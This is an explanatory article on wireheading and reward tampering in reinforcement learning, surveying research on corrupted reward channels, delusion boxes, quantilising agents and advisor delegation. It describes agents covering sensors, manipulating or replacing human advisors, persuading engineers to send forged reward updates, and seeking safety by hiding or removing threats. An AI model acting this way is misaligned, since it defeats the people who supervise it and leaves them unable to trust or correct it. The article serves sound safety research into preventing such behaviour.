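# Wireheading and corrupted advisors: designing agents that do not manipulate the signal that supervises them

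## What does it mean to corrupt an advisor's signal?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. In a video game, the game's points serve as the reward. For other tasks, people have to produce the reward by writing a scoring program, fitting a sensor, or rating what the system did. The program, the sensor and the rater are all part of the world the system acts on, so it can sometimes raise its reward by interfering with them instead of doing the task. AI researchers call this wireheading. When the guidance comes from a person, the problem includes misleading that person or cutting them off, as well as breaking sensors.

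### Agents, rewards and traps

The learning system is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is its *environment*. Their interaction is usually modeled as a *Markov decision process*. In each round, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and that action. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "go forward if the floor ahead is dirty, otherwise turn left."

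The modeller chooses what the state includes. For a robot vacuum cleaner, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the position of dirt and blocking objects in the house may be enough. For an agent acting in the wider world, it suggests the state of the entire universe. That state includes the sensor, the cable and the owner, and the agent's actions can change those just as they can move dirt.

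Studying wireheading requires distinguishing two rewards, though textbooks usually define only one. The *true reward* is the reward the designers intend, and the *observed reward* is the number the agent receives. Similarly, a teacher may want pupils to learn chemistry but can only hand out grades.

Rewards arrive over many rounds, so the agent needs a way to add them up. The standard way is *discounting*: a reward n rounds from now counts γⁿ times as much as one today, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value of a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is

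V = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

and the factor in front keeps V between 0 and 1 as well. The *horizon*, t = 1/(1 − γ), says roughly how many rounds matter. With γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 rounds, and the first 100 rounds carry about 63 per cent of the total weight. A student cramming for Friday's test has a short horizon, an apprentice learning a trade a long one.

*Regret* is the value an agent loses compared with the best policy for its actual environment. Suppose the best policy in some house earns a cleaning robot a reward of 0.6 a round, and the robot spends its first ten rounds bumping into furniture for no reward. Its regret is about 0.057 with a horizon of 100 and about 0.006 with a horizon of 1,000, so the loss from learning shrinks toward zero as the agent becomes more patient.

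Now suppose instead that the robot cleans well for ten rounds, then falls down the cellar stairs, and nobody ever finds it. Its regret is about 0.54 at the shorter horizon and 0.59 at the longer one. The bottom of the stairs is a *trap*, a state from which the robot can never recover the lost long-term value. Falling into a trap causes more regret when the horizon is longer.

The agent usually doesn't know at first which environment it is in. Instead, it has a set of *hypotheses*, each describing a possible environment and anyone who advises the agent, and a *prior*, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing anything. Similarly, someone who moves into an old flat might think that an unlabelled switch probably controls the hall light but might control the boiler.

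Suppose a cleaning robot comes to a closed door that might lead to a filthy room or to the cellar stairs, and it can't tell which from its side of the door. If it goes through, it may fall down the stairs and be lost. If it never goes through, it may leave most of the dirt in the house. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, describes the general problem in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). If the same action springs a trap in some environments but is necessary for good results in others, and no earlier observation distinguishes them, then no agent can guarantee near-optimal results in all of them.

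The obvious source of the missing knowledge is an *advisor* who already knows the house. An advisor is a person or process whose actions, answers or ratings the agent learns from. Kosoy's agent, for example, can hand single decisions over to one. The *advisor signal* is whatever the agent receives from the advisor, whether actions, advice, approval or reward. It helps only while it carries reliable information about what the designers want. A *corrupt state* is a situation in which the advisor signal, the observed reward or both no longer carry that information.

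### Where the word comes from

The story of wireheading begins in the early 1950s, when James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, was implanting electrodes in a region of the rat's midbrain and missed it in one animal. The experimenters gave that rat's brain a mild shock whenever it went to one corner of a large box, and the rat kept returning to that corner. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the discovery, and *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's own account of what followed.

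In the test most relevant to the later analogy, the experimenters withheld food from a rat for 24 hours, then put it on a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms. The rat received the stimulation halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point and always stopped there, never reaching the food. Another rat had a lever that switched on the current, and it stimulated its own brain about once every five seconds.

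Retellings tend to be grimmer. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, writes that the animals stimulated themselves without rest, lost all interest in food, water and sleep, and died early. Olds described an animal that pressed the lever about seven more times after the experimenter cut the current, and then went to sleep, though this was one early rat and later experiments may have had worse outcomes. The analogy with machines requires only that an animal stop short of the food because something else delivers the reward, not that it die. The evidence for this is good. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of research on brain self-stimulation, also reports that rats will pursue the stimulation in preference to food and water.

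Larry Niven's science fiction introduced the noun *wirehead* in 1969 for a person addicted to such a wire. The word had reached AI by the time Yudkowsky (2001) used "wireheading" in a section heading of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave a simple machine example. A chess-playing robot will have a register that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to make that count as high as possible, it doesn't need to play chess, because a small subprogram can keep adding to the register. Omohundro thought the danger depended on how the designers formulate the goal, and that a goal about real games of chess would avoid it.

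*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares a rat whose push on a lever sends current to its reward centre with an agent whose action raises the reward it observes. The experimenters built the lever and put the rat next to it, whereas an agent in an ordinary workplace has to find or make a way to raise its observed reward.

At least one early program corrupted its own ratings. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, revised its own rules in search of interesting discoveries and rated each rule by how often it had contributed to a good result. Yampolskiy recounts that one rule emerged that only looked up highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. Its rating became very high because it appeared to have contributed to almost every good result. Lenat responded by putting the scoring code where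 Eurisko could not modify it.

### A broken measure and a badly chosen one

An agent can also score well and do the job badly while every part of the scoring works as its builders intended. If the robot is rewarded for each gram of dirt it picks up, it may empty its bag onto the carpet and pick up the same dirt again. The scale is accurate, but the designers chose the wrong thing to weigh. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this *reward gaming*, and contrasts it with *reward tampering*, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. The robot would be tampering if it leaned on the scale to raise the reading. Similarly, pupils who memorise last year's questions are gaming the exam, while those who hack into the computer to change their grades (a case on Yampolskiy's list of human parallels) are tampering.

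The distinction matters because the repairs differ. Designers can in principle cure gaming with a better reward, such as one that counts clean floor instead of grams. But a more accurate measure may not help against an agent that bypasses or rewrites it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests that designers may then have to better protect the software and hardware that compute the reward, and the feedback that trains it, from tampering. Similarly, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) holds that reward hacking as seen so far calls for better specification, whereas wireheading calls for architectures in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them.

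Researchers use these terms less consistently than this suggests. Africa and Ting count wireheading as a subset of *reward hacking*, which means collecting reward in ways the designers did not intend, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) calls it a particularly difficult form of reward hacking to avoid. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming. They also divide tampering by whether the agent changes the reward function itself, including the feedback that trains it, or the information that function receives, as when the agent covers a camera. *Tampering* in the broad sense is any action by the agent that alters the reward or feedback process, and *wireheading* is tampering that raises the measured reward. A robot that knocks its own sensor loose and scores zero from then on has therefore tampered without wireheading.

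Some cases are hard to classify. Africa and Ting mention a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. They list this as ordinary reward hacking, and the gripper never touched the camera or the scoring. But it did corrupt the information the score was based on, which is close to what Everitt and colleagues mean by tampering with the reward function's input. A designer could reasonably try to fix the problem with either a better criterion or a second camera.

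### Three ways to lose an advisor

A human advisor's signal can be corrupted in more ways than a device's. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy names three kinds of event that can turn a human operator into a corrupt advisor: sabotage of the channel that carries data from the operator to the AI, manipulation of the operator, and replacement of the operator by a different entity. She uses "wireheading" only for the sabotage, which is a narrower use than most.

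After sabotage, the person is still as good a guide as before. The owner of the cleaning robot still knows which rooms are dirty and still presses the right buttons on the remote control. But the robot has jammed the receiver, or found a way to feed it "well done" all day. If someone notices the problem, the owner can walk over and repeat the message in person.

An agent that manipulates its advisor leaves the channel intact but corrupts the judgement sent through it. The robot might steer the owner away from the filthy rooms, or wear her down until she approves of anything. Encrypting the remote control would not prevent this. Everitt and colleagues cite a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". In their view, if this is true and the intended task was to serve useful content, these systems already tamper with their reward process.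 Everything an agent does in front of a person influences that person somehow, so people disagree about where manipulation starts.

Replacement means that someone or something other than the advisor supplies the signal. For example, the robot passes the remote to a toddler, or to a script that presses the green button every ten seconds. The new source may be consistent, and the agent could learn to predict it very well, but it carries no information about what the owner wants. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer, works out that it can design its own update, and installs a reward function that always reads maximum. A digital signature on each update might catch this forgery, but it would not catch an update from an engineer at the manufacturer whom the agent had persuaded to send it.

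An advisor's signal can be corrupted without the agent causing it. A dog that chews through the cable makes the signal as unreliable as a robot that cuts it. Whether the agent caused the corruption matters when deciding which actions to prevent, but once the signal is unreliable, the agent faces the same problem either way.

### The robot that covers its sensor

A small example shows how strong the incentive to corrupt a signal can be. A cleaning robot is rewarded each round according to how little dirt its sensor detects. Cleaning gives an observed reward of 0.6 a round, which is also the true reward because the sensor is accurate. The robot's only other option is to cover the sensor permanently. From that round on, the sensor detects no dirt, so the observed reward is 1 a round, but the floor goes uncleaned, so the true reward is 0.

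The long-run values follow from the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A constant reward r therefore has the value (1 − γ) × r/(1 − γ) = r, whatever the discount factor.

| Policy | Observed value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean every round | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cover the sensor at once | 1 | 0 |

Covering the sensor gives the robot 0.4 more observed value than cleaning, but it forfeits all the true value the robot could have earned. With γ = 0.99, a robot that cleans for fifty rounds and then covers the sensor has an observed value of about 0.84 and a true value of about 0.24. Its true value is higher than that of a robot that covers the sensor immediately, but its observed value is lower.

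Covering the sensor does so much harm largely because the cover is permanent. If the owner came home after twenty rounds and took it off, a robot with a long horizon would lose only a little true value, as it did when it bumped into the furniture. Because nobody removes the cover, the covered state is a trap in terms of true reward, as final as a fall down the cellar stairs. But the covered state also has the highest observed reward in the house, while the stairs score badly on both observed and true reward.

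Work on this problem centres on two questions. The first is whether a model should represent corruption as a state with its own pair of rewards, like the covered sensor, or, as Kosoy does, as an event in the agent's history after which the advisor may no longer be a relevant signal. The second is what stops the agent from entering the corrupt state when the reward it observes there is higher than anywhere else.

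## Why is reward alone not enough to detect corruption?

The cleaning robot observes a reward of 1 a round when it covers the sensor and 0.6 when it cleans. A more patient robot would still cover the sensor. Learning more about the house helps only under assumptions about how the reward can go wrong, and the robot can't check those assumptions from the reward.

### Tampering wins at every discount factor

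Suppose an agent has a tampering action that brings an observed reward of 1 in every state, and that honest work brings at most r on average, where r is less than 1. An agent that tampers now and in every later round has an observed value of 1, the highest possible. An agent that works honestly this round gets at most r now. It can't get more than 1 a round afterwards, so its value is at most

(1 − γ)r + γ.

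Tampering at once therefore earns more, by at least (1 − γ)(1 − r), which is positive for every discount factor γ below 1. Africa and Ting prove this as a lemma. In their model, ordinary actions affect what the agent observes only by changing the world, while the tampering action affects the observation directly. They sum discounted rewards without the factor 1 − γ, so their margin is 1 − r at every discount factor. In that sum, each round the robot spends cleaning before it covers the sensor reduces the robot's total by 0.4, discounted for that round.

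The conditions do real work here. If honest work already earned the full reward, the agent would gain nothing by tampering. And tampering may not last. Suppose that after each round with the sensor covered, there is a probability d that the owner notices and switches the robot off for good. Covering the sensor then has the observed value

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − d)).

With a horizon of 100 rounds, this beats the 0.6 from cleaning only if d is below about 0.7 per cent. With a horizon of 1,000, d has to be below about 0.07 per cent. So even a small risk of discovery would keep a robot with a long horizon cleaning, provided the robot can't reduce the risk. If it can also lock the front door, the original numbers apply again.

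### The delusion box

The incentive can also arise with objectives other than reward. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives four idealised agents a *delusion box*, which sits between the world and the agent and turns each observation from the world into the one the agent receives. In every round, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes the program that the box runs. The box initially passes observations through unchanged.

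All four agents are modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history and gives more weight to simpler ones. No real computer could run these agents. They differ in what they maximise and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it keep using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which is part of its observations | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
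| Goal-seeking | Reaching early a set of observations that counts as success | Yes, when faking success is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many candidate environments it can rule out | No |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to having one, and r̄ the reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore start using the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 71 per cent when r̄ = 0.6.

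The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box because it writes the box's program itself. The program's output can't help it rule out any environment that contains a box, so it has to look at the world to learn more. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an ideal version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to converge to it. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of them have proofs. The agent's usefulness is also limited, since an agent that only collects knowledge doesn't do tasks such as cleaning a floor.

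An agent with a delusion box can still lose reward if the world can damage the agent. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can read and overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case with only two possible programs, the ideal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to keep its code unchanged, because it already has maximum reward and could lose it only by losing its code. They suggest that one likely course for the goal-seeking agent is to find safety first, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box.

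Hibbard answered that an agent should apply its utility function to a model of the environment instead of to its raw observations. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard thought an agent without one would fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot herself. Even if this approach settles how an agent should treat the facts of its environment, it leaves open how the agent can learn which of those facts are good when its only evidence is a reward that may be corrupt.

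### True reward, observed reward and the function between them

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, turned this into a precise problem. A *corrupt reward decision process* is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, in which each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. It has one extra part, a *corruption function* C, which turns the true reward into the observed one:

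R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)).

The agent receives the observed reward R̂(s) and never sees the true reward R(s). In the cleaning robot's house, the corruption function C leaves the reward unchanged while the sensor is uncovered and changes any reward to 1 once the sensor is covered.

Corruption is a harder problem than noise. If a sensor reads a little high one day and a little low the next, the errors average out, so an agent can learn from it by taking many readings. A covered sensor reads 1 every time, so taking more readings doesn't correct the error.

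The model leaves out why the two rewards differ. In one of the paper's examples, a program playing a boat-racing game got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while it lost every race. The program gamed its reward without tampering with it, but the corruption function represents this case the same way as the robot's. This makes the results general, but it also means a designer can't use the model to decide whether to fix the criterion or protect the sensor.

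The agent knows the class of processes it might be in, but not which one. Everitt and colleagues judge a policy by its worst-case regret, which is its highest regret in true reward across all processes in the class.

### The mirror world

The first result is a *no-free-lunch theorem*, which shows that no method does well across all possible problems. If the class of problems contains every true reward function and every corruption function, with rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst regret any policy could have.

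The proof pairs every world with a mirror world. If a world has true reward R and corruption function C, its mirror world gives each state s the true reward 1 − R(s), which reverses the ranking of the states. The mirror world's corruption function turns a true reward x in state s into C_s(1 − x), so the observed reward is C_s(R(s)) in both worlds. An agent therefore sees the same things in both worlds and takes the same actions with the same probabilities.

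Let G be the true reward the agent collects over t rounds in the original world, and let M and m be the most and least that any policy could collect there. The agent's regret in that world is M − G. In the mirror world, the agent collects t − G and the best policy collects t − m, because the worst behaviour in the original world is the best in the mirror world. The agent's regret there is therefore G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Choosing the world in which M − m is largest gives the theorem.

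The agent can be as clever as you like, since nothing in the proof limits its memory or computing power.

### Two worlds for the cleaning robot

The robot's house is a minimal example of the theorem. In world A, covering the sensor corrupts the reward, and the covered state is truly worth 0. In world B, the covered state is truly worth 1, perhaps because the sensor is a camera and the owner would much rather have it disabled than have a clean floor. In both worlds, cleaning is worth 0.6, and the robot observes a reward of 0.6 when it cleans and 1 when it has covered the sensor.

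Suppose the robot covers the sensor at the start with probability p, and otherwise cleans forever. It can't tell the worlds apart, so p must be the same in each.

| | Best true value | Robot's true value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0.6 | 0.6(1 − p) | 0.6p |
| World B | 1 | 0.6 + 0.4p | 0.4(1 − p) |

A robot that never covers the sensor risks a regret of 0.4, and one that always covers it risks 0.6. The best compromise is to cover it with a probability p that makes the regrets in the two worlds equal. Solving 0.6p = 0.4(1 − p) gives p = 0.4 and a regret of 0.24 in either world, which more experience cannot reduce.

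Cleaning is worth 0.6 in both worlds, so world B isn't an exact mirror of world A. In an exact mirror, cleaning would be worth 0.4, and the best choice would be p = 0.5, with a regret of 0.3. Trusting the bare sensor, a modest assumption about where corruption can happen, therefore reduces the unavoidable regret from 0.3 to 0.24.

A robot with a prior can choose between covering the sensor and cleaning without tossing a coin. If it gives world B a probability of b, covering the sensor has an expected true value of b and cleaning has an expected true value of 0.6, so it covers the sensor when b is above 0.6. But without an advisor, no later observation will change b, so the designer who chose the prior has already made the decision. An advisor who knows the house could change b, because the advisor's refusal to cover the sensor would give the robot evidence it can't get from the reward.

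### Limiting how much can go wrong

The obvious fix is to rule out the most extreme kinds of corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that designers have made some states safe, such as those in which the robot is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment. It has no traps, the agent can stay in any state indefinitely, and high rewards are common: at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have a true reward of 0.9 or more, and so on.

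Even under these assumptions, two natural agents can do almost as badly as possible. One maximises the observed reward. The other treats the observed reward purely as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. For each agent, there is a class of processes that meets all the assumptions and in which the agent's average regret per round approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99.

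The observed-reward agent fails because the state with the highest reading may be corrupt. The true-reward agent does no better, as a simple example shows. Suppose there are ten states, with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The agent visits them all and, because its prior treats perfect scores as likely to be corrupt, settles in the state that reads 0.9. But the class also contains a world with exactly these readings in which that state is truly worth 0.1 and the state that reads 0.1 is truly worth 1. Only those two states are corrupt in that world, yet the agent forever gets 0.9 less per round than it would in the best state. If it had settled in any other state, it would have done badly in a similar world.

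This result concerns the worst world in the class. By definition, the true-reward agent performs best on average under its own prior, so someone who trusts that prior has little reason to worry. But corruption doesn't occur at random, and in the paper's examples the corrupt state is the one the agent prefers.

### Asking about a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other evidence that could contradict a high reward from a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that can also learn about a state without being in it. For example, a robot in the kitchen might ask a person how valuable it is to stand in the shower. Such feedback is called *decoupled*, and designers can also use it to train agents.

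A corrupt state may give false information about any other state. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a safe state or from more than 2q states. With more than 2q observations, the agent takes a majority vote. At most q observations are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right, and the right ones all agree. The vote therefore requires three observing states if one state may be corrupt, and five if two may be.

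Information from two states is sometimes enough to establish what each state is worth. Suppose there are only two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. If the agent is told in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, this must be true, because both states would have to be corrupt for it to be false. An agent that learns about each state only from inside it would see the same two numbers, but could rule out only one of the four possibilities, that the first state is worth 1 and the second 0.

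With enough observers, the average regret of the true-reward agent shrinks to zero. This guarantee has two weaknesses for a household robot.

The observers have to fail separately. Three cameras on one cable count as one observer if the robot can cut the cable. If the robot can persuade the owner that a covered sensor is fine, she will say so in every room. q has to allow for such common causes, which counting cameras won't reveal. Everitt and colleagues limit the assumption mainly to sensory errors, and think mistaken human evaluations probably call for a different analysis.

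The proof also relies on the agent exploring until it has used every observation point, including the corrupt ones. This is harmless if the agent can always leave a corrupt state. But if the state is a trap, like the permanently covered sensor, an agent that enters it to find out whether it is corrupt can't get back out.

Everitt and colleagues also compare sources of information. Stories and careful human evaluations do well because an agent can get them in many places or in the laboratory. Watching a person act is less reliable because the person's actions mostly give evidence about states a step or two away. In one of their examples, an agent with no interest in corrupting its evidence misreads a person's actions in a corrupt state and concludes that the person wants to stay there. Since no other state offers evidence about this preference, the agent stays there permanently.

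### Choosing at random among good states

If reward is the only information available, the agent can still avoid maximising the reward it observes. A *quantilising* agent, an idea that Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor, visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least some threshold δ, and stays there.

Suppose there are 100 states, at most one of them corrupt, and δ is 0.9. Under the easy-environment assumption, at least ten states have a true reward of 0.9 or more. If the corrupt state is on the list only because its observed reward is falsely high, it is one of at least ten, so the agent avoids it with a probability of at least 0.9. The agent's expected true reward is then at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and its regret is at most 0.19. Under the same assumptions, an agent that chooses the state with the highest observed reward can have a regret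 of 0.99.

The threshold trades quality against safety in numbers.

| Threshold δ | Good states, at least | Chance of the corrupt state, at most | Expected true reward, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 2% | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0.98 | 2 | 50% | 0.49 |

For q corrupt states among N, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/N), and the bound on average regret is

1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9. They compared quantilising agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action. With four goal tiles, Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile and earned an average true reward of about 0.01, while the quantilising agent with the recommended threshold of 0.8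 earned 0.77. The quantilising agent earned 0.50 with two goal tiles and only 0.05 with one. With one goal tile, good tiles no longer outnumber corrupt ones, so the theory guarantees little. But choosing evenly between the two tiles would have earned 0.45, so this doesn't fully explain the low result.

The cleaning robot has the same problem. It has one way to clean and one way to cover the sensor, so a quantilising robot with a low threshold chooses between them with equal probability. With a threshold above 0.6, it always covers the sensor. Quantilising helps if corruption is rare, which is plausible when an agent can tamper with its sensor only through a long and unusual sequence of actions. If the agent can reach a delusion box from every state, every state is potentially corrupt and the bound is useless. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent's own actions can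 change the corruption function.

### Corruption that shows up as a spike

Corrupt rewards might be detectable because they look unusual. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes that true reward varies smoothly, meaning that the true rewards of any two states x and y never differ by more than the distance d(x, y) between them. It also assumes that the observed reward in a corrupt state breaks this rule more badly than it does in any uncorrupted state.

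The algorithm ranks the states by how badly they break the rule and checks them in order, starting with the worst. It marks a state as corrupt if its reward conflicts with any unmarked state, and stops at the first state without such a conflict. Under the assumptions, this finds exactly the corrupt states. The agent then replaces each corrupt reward with the lowest value that the uncorrupted states allow. If at least one policy that is optimal for the true rewards avoids all the corrupt states, any policy that is optimal for the repaired rewards is also optimal for the true ones.

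On two five-by-five grids, a standard learning algorithm trained on the corrupt reward earned a true reward of 48, when the best possible was 64. With the repair, it reached 64 on both grids, even though the best path on one of them ran through a corrupt tile, which breaks the condition in the proof. It needed about twice as many episodes as an algorithm trained on the true reward.

The method's weakness is that somebody has to supply the distance between states. Suppose the robot is in a filthy room where its reading is 0.2, and it covers the sensor. The reading jumps to 1 although the room hasn't changed. If the distance between "filthy room, bare sensor" and "filthy room, covered sensor" is small, the algorithm flags the jump as a spike. But in world B the true reward also jumps, so the distance there would have to be large. Whoever sets the distance must therefore already know which world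 the robot is in. The method is still useful when designers know in general how fast true reward can change but don't know where the faults are. It would be less effective against an agent that wears its owner down over several months, because her ratings might rise without ever jumping.

### The message and what it refers to

The problems so far involve a reward that is already wrong somewhere, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that even a reward that has always been right can lead an agent to tamper with it. When people send a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, the agent has to work out what satisfied them. It may conclude that it was the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

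The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* describes a thought experiment in which designers have a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box removes every difficulty about measurement. To get the number to the agent, the designers point a camera at the box and have software read the digits. Two hypotheses then fit everything the agent has seen. The box hypothesis is that reward depends on the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that it depends on the number the camera reads.

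An experiment can disprove the hypothesis that reward is the number on the box, but not the hypothesis that reward is the signal sent to the agent. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the agent receives a reward of 1, the box hypothesis is false. If the designers have installed a guard that detects cards and sends 0, the agent learns that cards don't work. This result doesn't rule out the signal hypothesis, because the agent still receives the reward that was sent.

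Getting from this ambiguity to an agent that seizes control of its reward takes six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands what learning costs and what it is worth, and acts accordingly.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses is cheap, whichever of them is true.
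5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough options can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent wherever winning is possible.

The third and fourth are the most open to objection, and they are connected. Suppose a round spent on the card trick earns nothing if the box hypothesis is true, but under the camera hypothesis the agent can hold up the card forever and collect 1 a round instead of 0.6. With a horizon of 100 rounds, the agent risks an average of 0.006 a round to gain 0.4, so the experiment is worthwhile if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 1.5 per cent. With a horizon of two rounds, it risks 0.3 a round, and the probability has to be above 43 per cent. A moderate bias against the camera hypothesis could therefore be enough to make a short-sighted agent leave the card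 alone, while a far-sighted one would need a very strong bias. Short horizons, which Cohen and colleagues list as myopia, can therefore avoid the problem in tasks that produce results quickly, but they are little use for a project that takes years.

Whether a strong bias is plausible depends on what the agent has to understand. For a program that has only seen chess positions, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about a memory cell in a computer. An agent that works in the wider world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

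The second assumption fails for agents deliberately built to do something other than maximise expected reward, such as quantilising agents and agents that avoid any action with a possible bad outcome. Cohen and colleagues list both approaches, along with their concerns about each. These agents are likely to perform worse, as the quantilising bound of 0.81 instead of 1 suggests.

One could also reject the first assumption, because a trained system may not be pursuing reward at all and so may never form hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Whether this is true is partly an empirical question about particular systems. But an agent that has to master one unfamiliar game after another will do badly unless it works out what earns points in each, which is very close to asking where reward comes from.

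The last two assumptions are harder to assess. Physical containment could make the fifth false if the agent's actions can't reach the camera before its task ends. The sixth is nearly true by definition of "sufficiently advanced", so an objector would have to argue that nobody will build such an agent. Both assumptions matter for the larger conclusion that the agent overcomes people who try to stop it, but neither is needed for a robot to cover a sensor within reach of its own arm.

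## How can asking an advisor keep an agent out of corrupt states?

The cleaning robot can't tell from its reward whether covering the sensor is worthless (world A) or what the owner most wants (world B), but the owner knows. Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that can hand such choices to an advisor. She proves that, with a good enough advisor, an agent can come close to the best possible value without visiting corrupt states to find out what they are like.

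### Handing over the decision

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working backwards from someone's behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. In the cooperative version, a person who knows the reward function and a machine that doesn't both act in pursuit of it. Kosoy's model is a special case in which the person acts only when the machine asks. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent picks an ordinary action, such as "clean", or plays the delegation action ⊥.
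2. If it plays ⊥, the advisor picks an ordinary action from the same list, and that action takes effect.
3. The agent sees what the advisor did and what happened next.
4. The agent updates the probabilities of its hypotheses.

Each hypothesis describes how the environment responds to actions, how much reward each course of events deserves, and how the advisor behaves. The advisor's behaviour depends on the reward, so the agent can learn about the reward by watching the advisor, without ever receiving any reward itself. If the owner always starts with the kitchen, the agent gives more probability to hypotheses in which the kitchen matters most.

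Delegation also helps an agent avoid traps. For example, a robot that can't tell whether a closed door hides the cellar stairs can watch whether the advisor opens it.

The model doesn't require a Markov decision process, so what happens next, and how much reward it deserves, may depend on the whole history. Kosoy mentions a similar setting from 1997 but found few theoretical results about it. Nearly all the research she found dealt with Markov decision processes.

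### The nearly rational advisor

The advisor may make mistakes, but costly mistakes have to be much rarer than cheap ones. Let V be the value of the best policy from the present moment on, and let Q(a) be the value of taking action a now and then acting as well as possible. The loss of action a is

ℓ(a) = V − Q(a).

An advisor is *β-rational* if, for every action a,

probability of a ≤ e^(−β·ℓ(a)) × probability of the advisor's likeliest action.

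With β = 10, the advisor can take an action that loses 0.1 of the total value at most 37 per cent as often as her favourite action. For an action that loses 0.5, the limit is 0.7 per cent. Her favourite action must also be optimal, because if it had a positive loss, the definition would require it to be less likely than itself, which is impossible.

The losses here are fractions of the value over the whole horizon. Idling for one round of a t-round horizon loses only about 1/t, because the robot can go back to work in the next round. With a million rounds and β = 10, the advisor could idle almost exactly as often as she works, and the agent would learn almost nothing about which she prefers. β therefore has to grow with the horizon.

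Kosoy's theorem requires the advisor's β to grow faster than t^(2/3). This condition is easy to meet when reward depends only on the latest action and observation. If the advisor then weighs the options by their next reward, always with the same degree of sloppiness, her β is proportional to t, which satisfies the theorem. But an environment of that kind has no traps. In a house with cellar stairs, which are a trap, an advisor who looked only at the next reward would not meet the theorem's requirements.

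### When the agent asks

For each ordinary action, the agent averages the loss over its remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. If some action has an expected loss below

1/(β·t^(1/3)),

the agent takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Otherwise it delegates. A more rational advisor makes the threshold lower, so the agent asks more readily when the advice is better.

The rule works because the agent asks only when the answer is informative. Under every hypothesis, at least one action has no loss. So if every action has a high average loss across the hypotheses, they must differ in which actions are good. The advisor would then behave differently under different hypotheses, so her behavior is evidence about which one is true. When one action is good under every hypothesis, the agent can take it without asking, even if the hypotheses differ in every other way.

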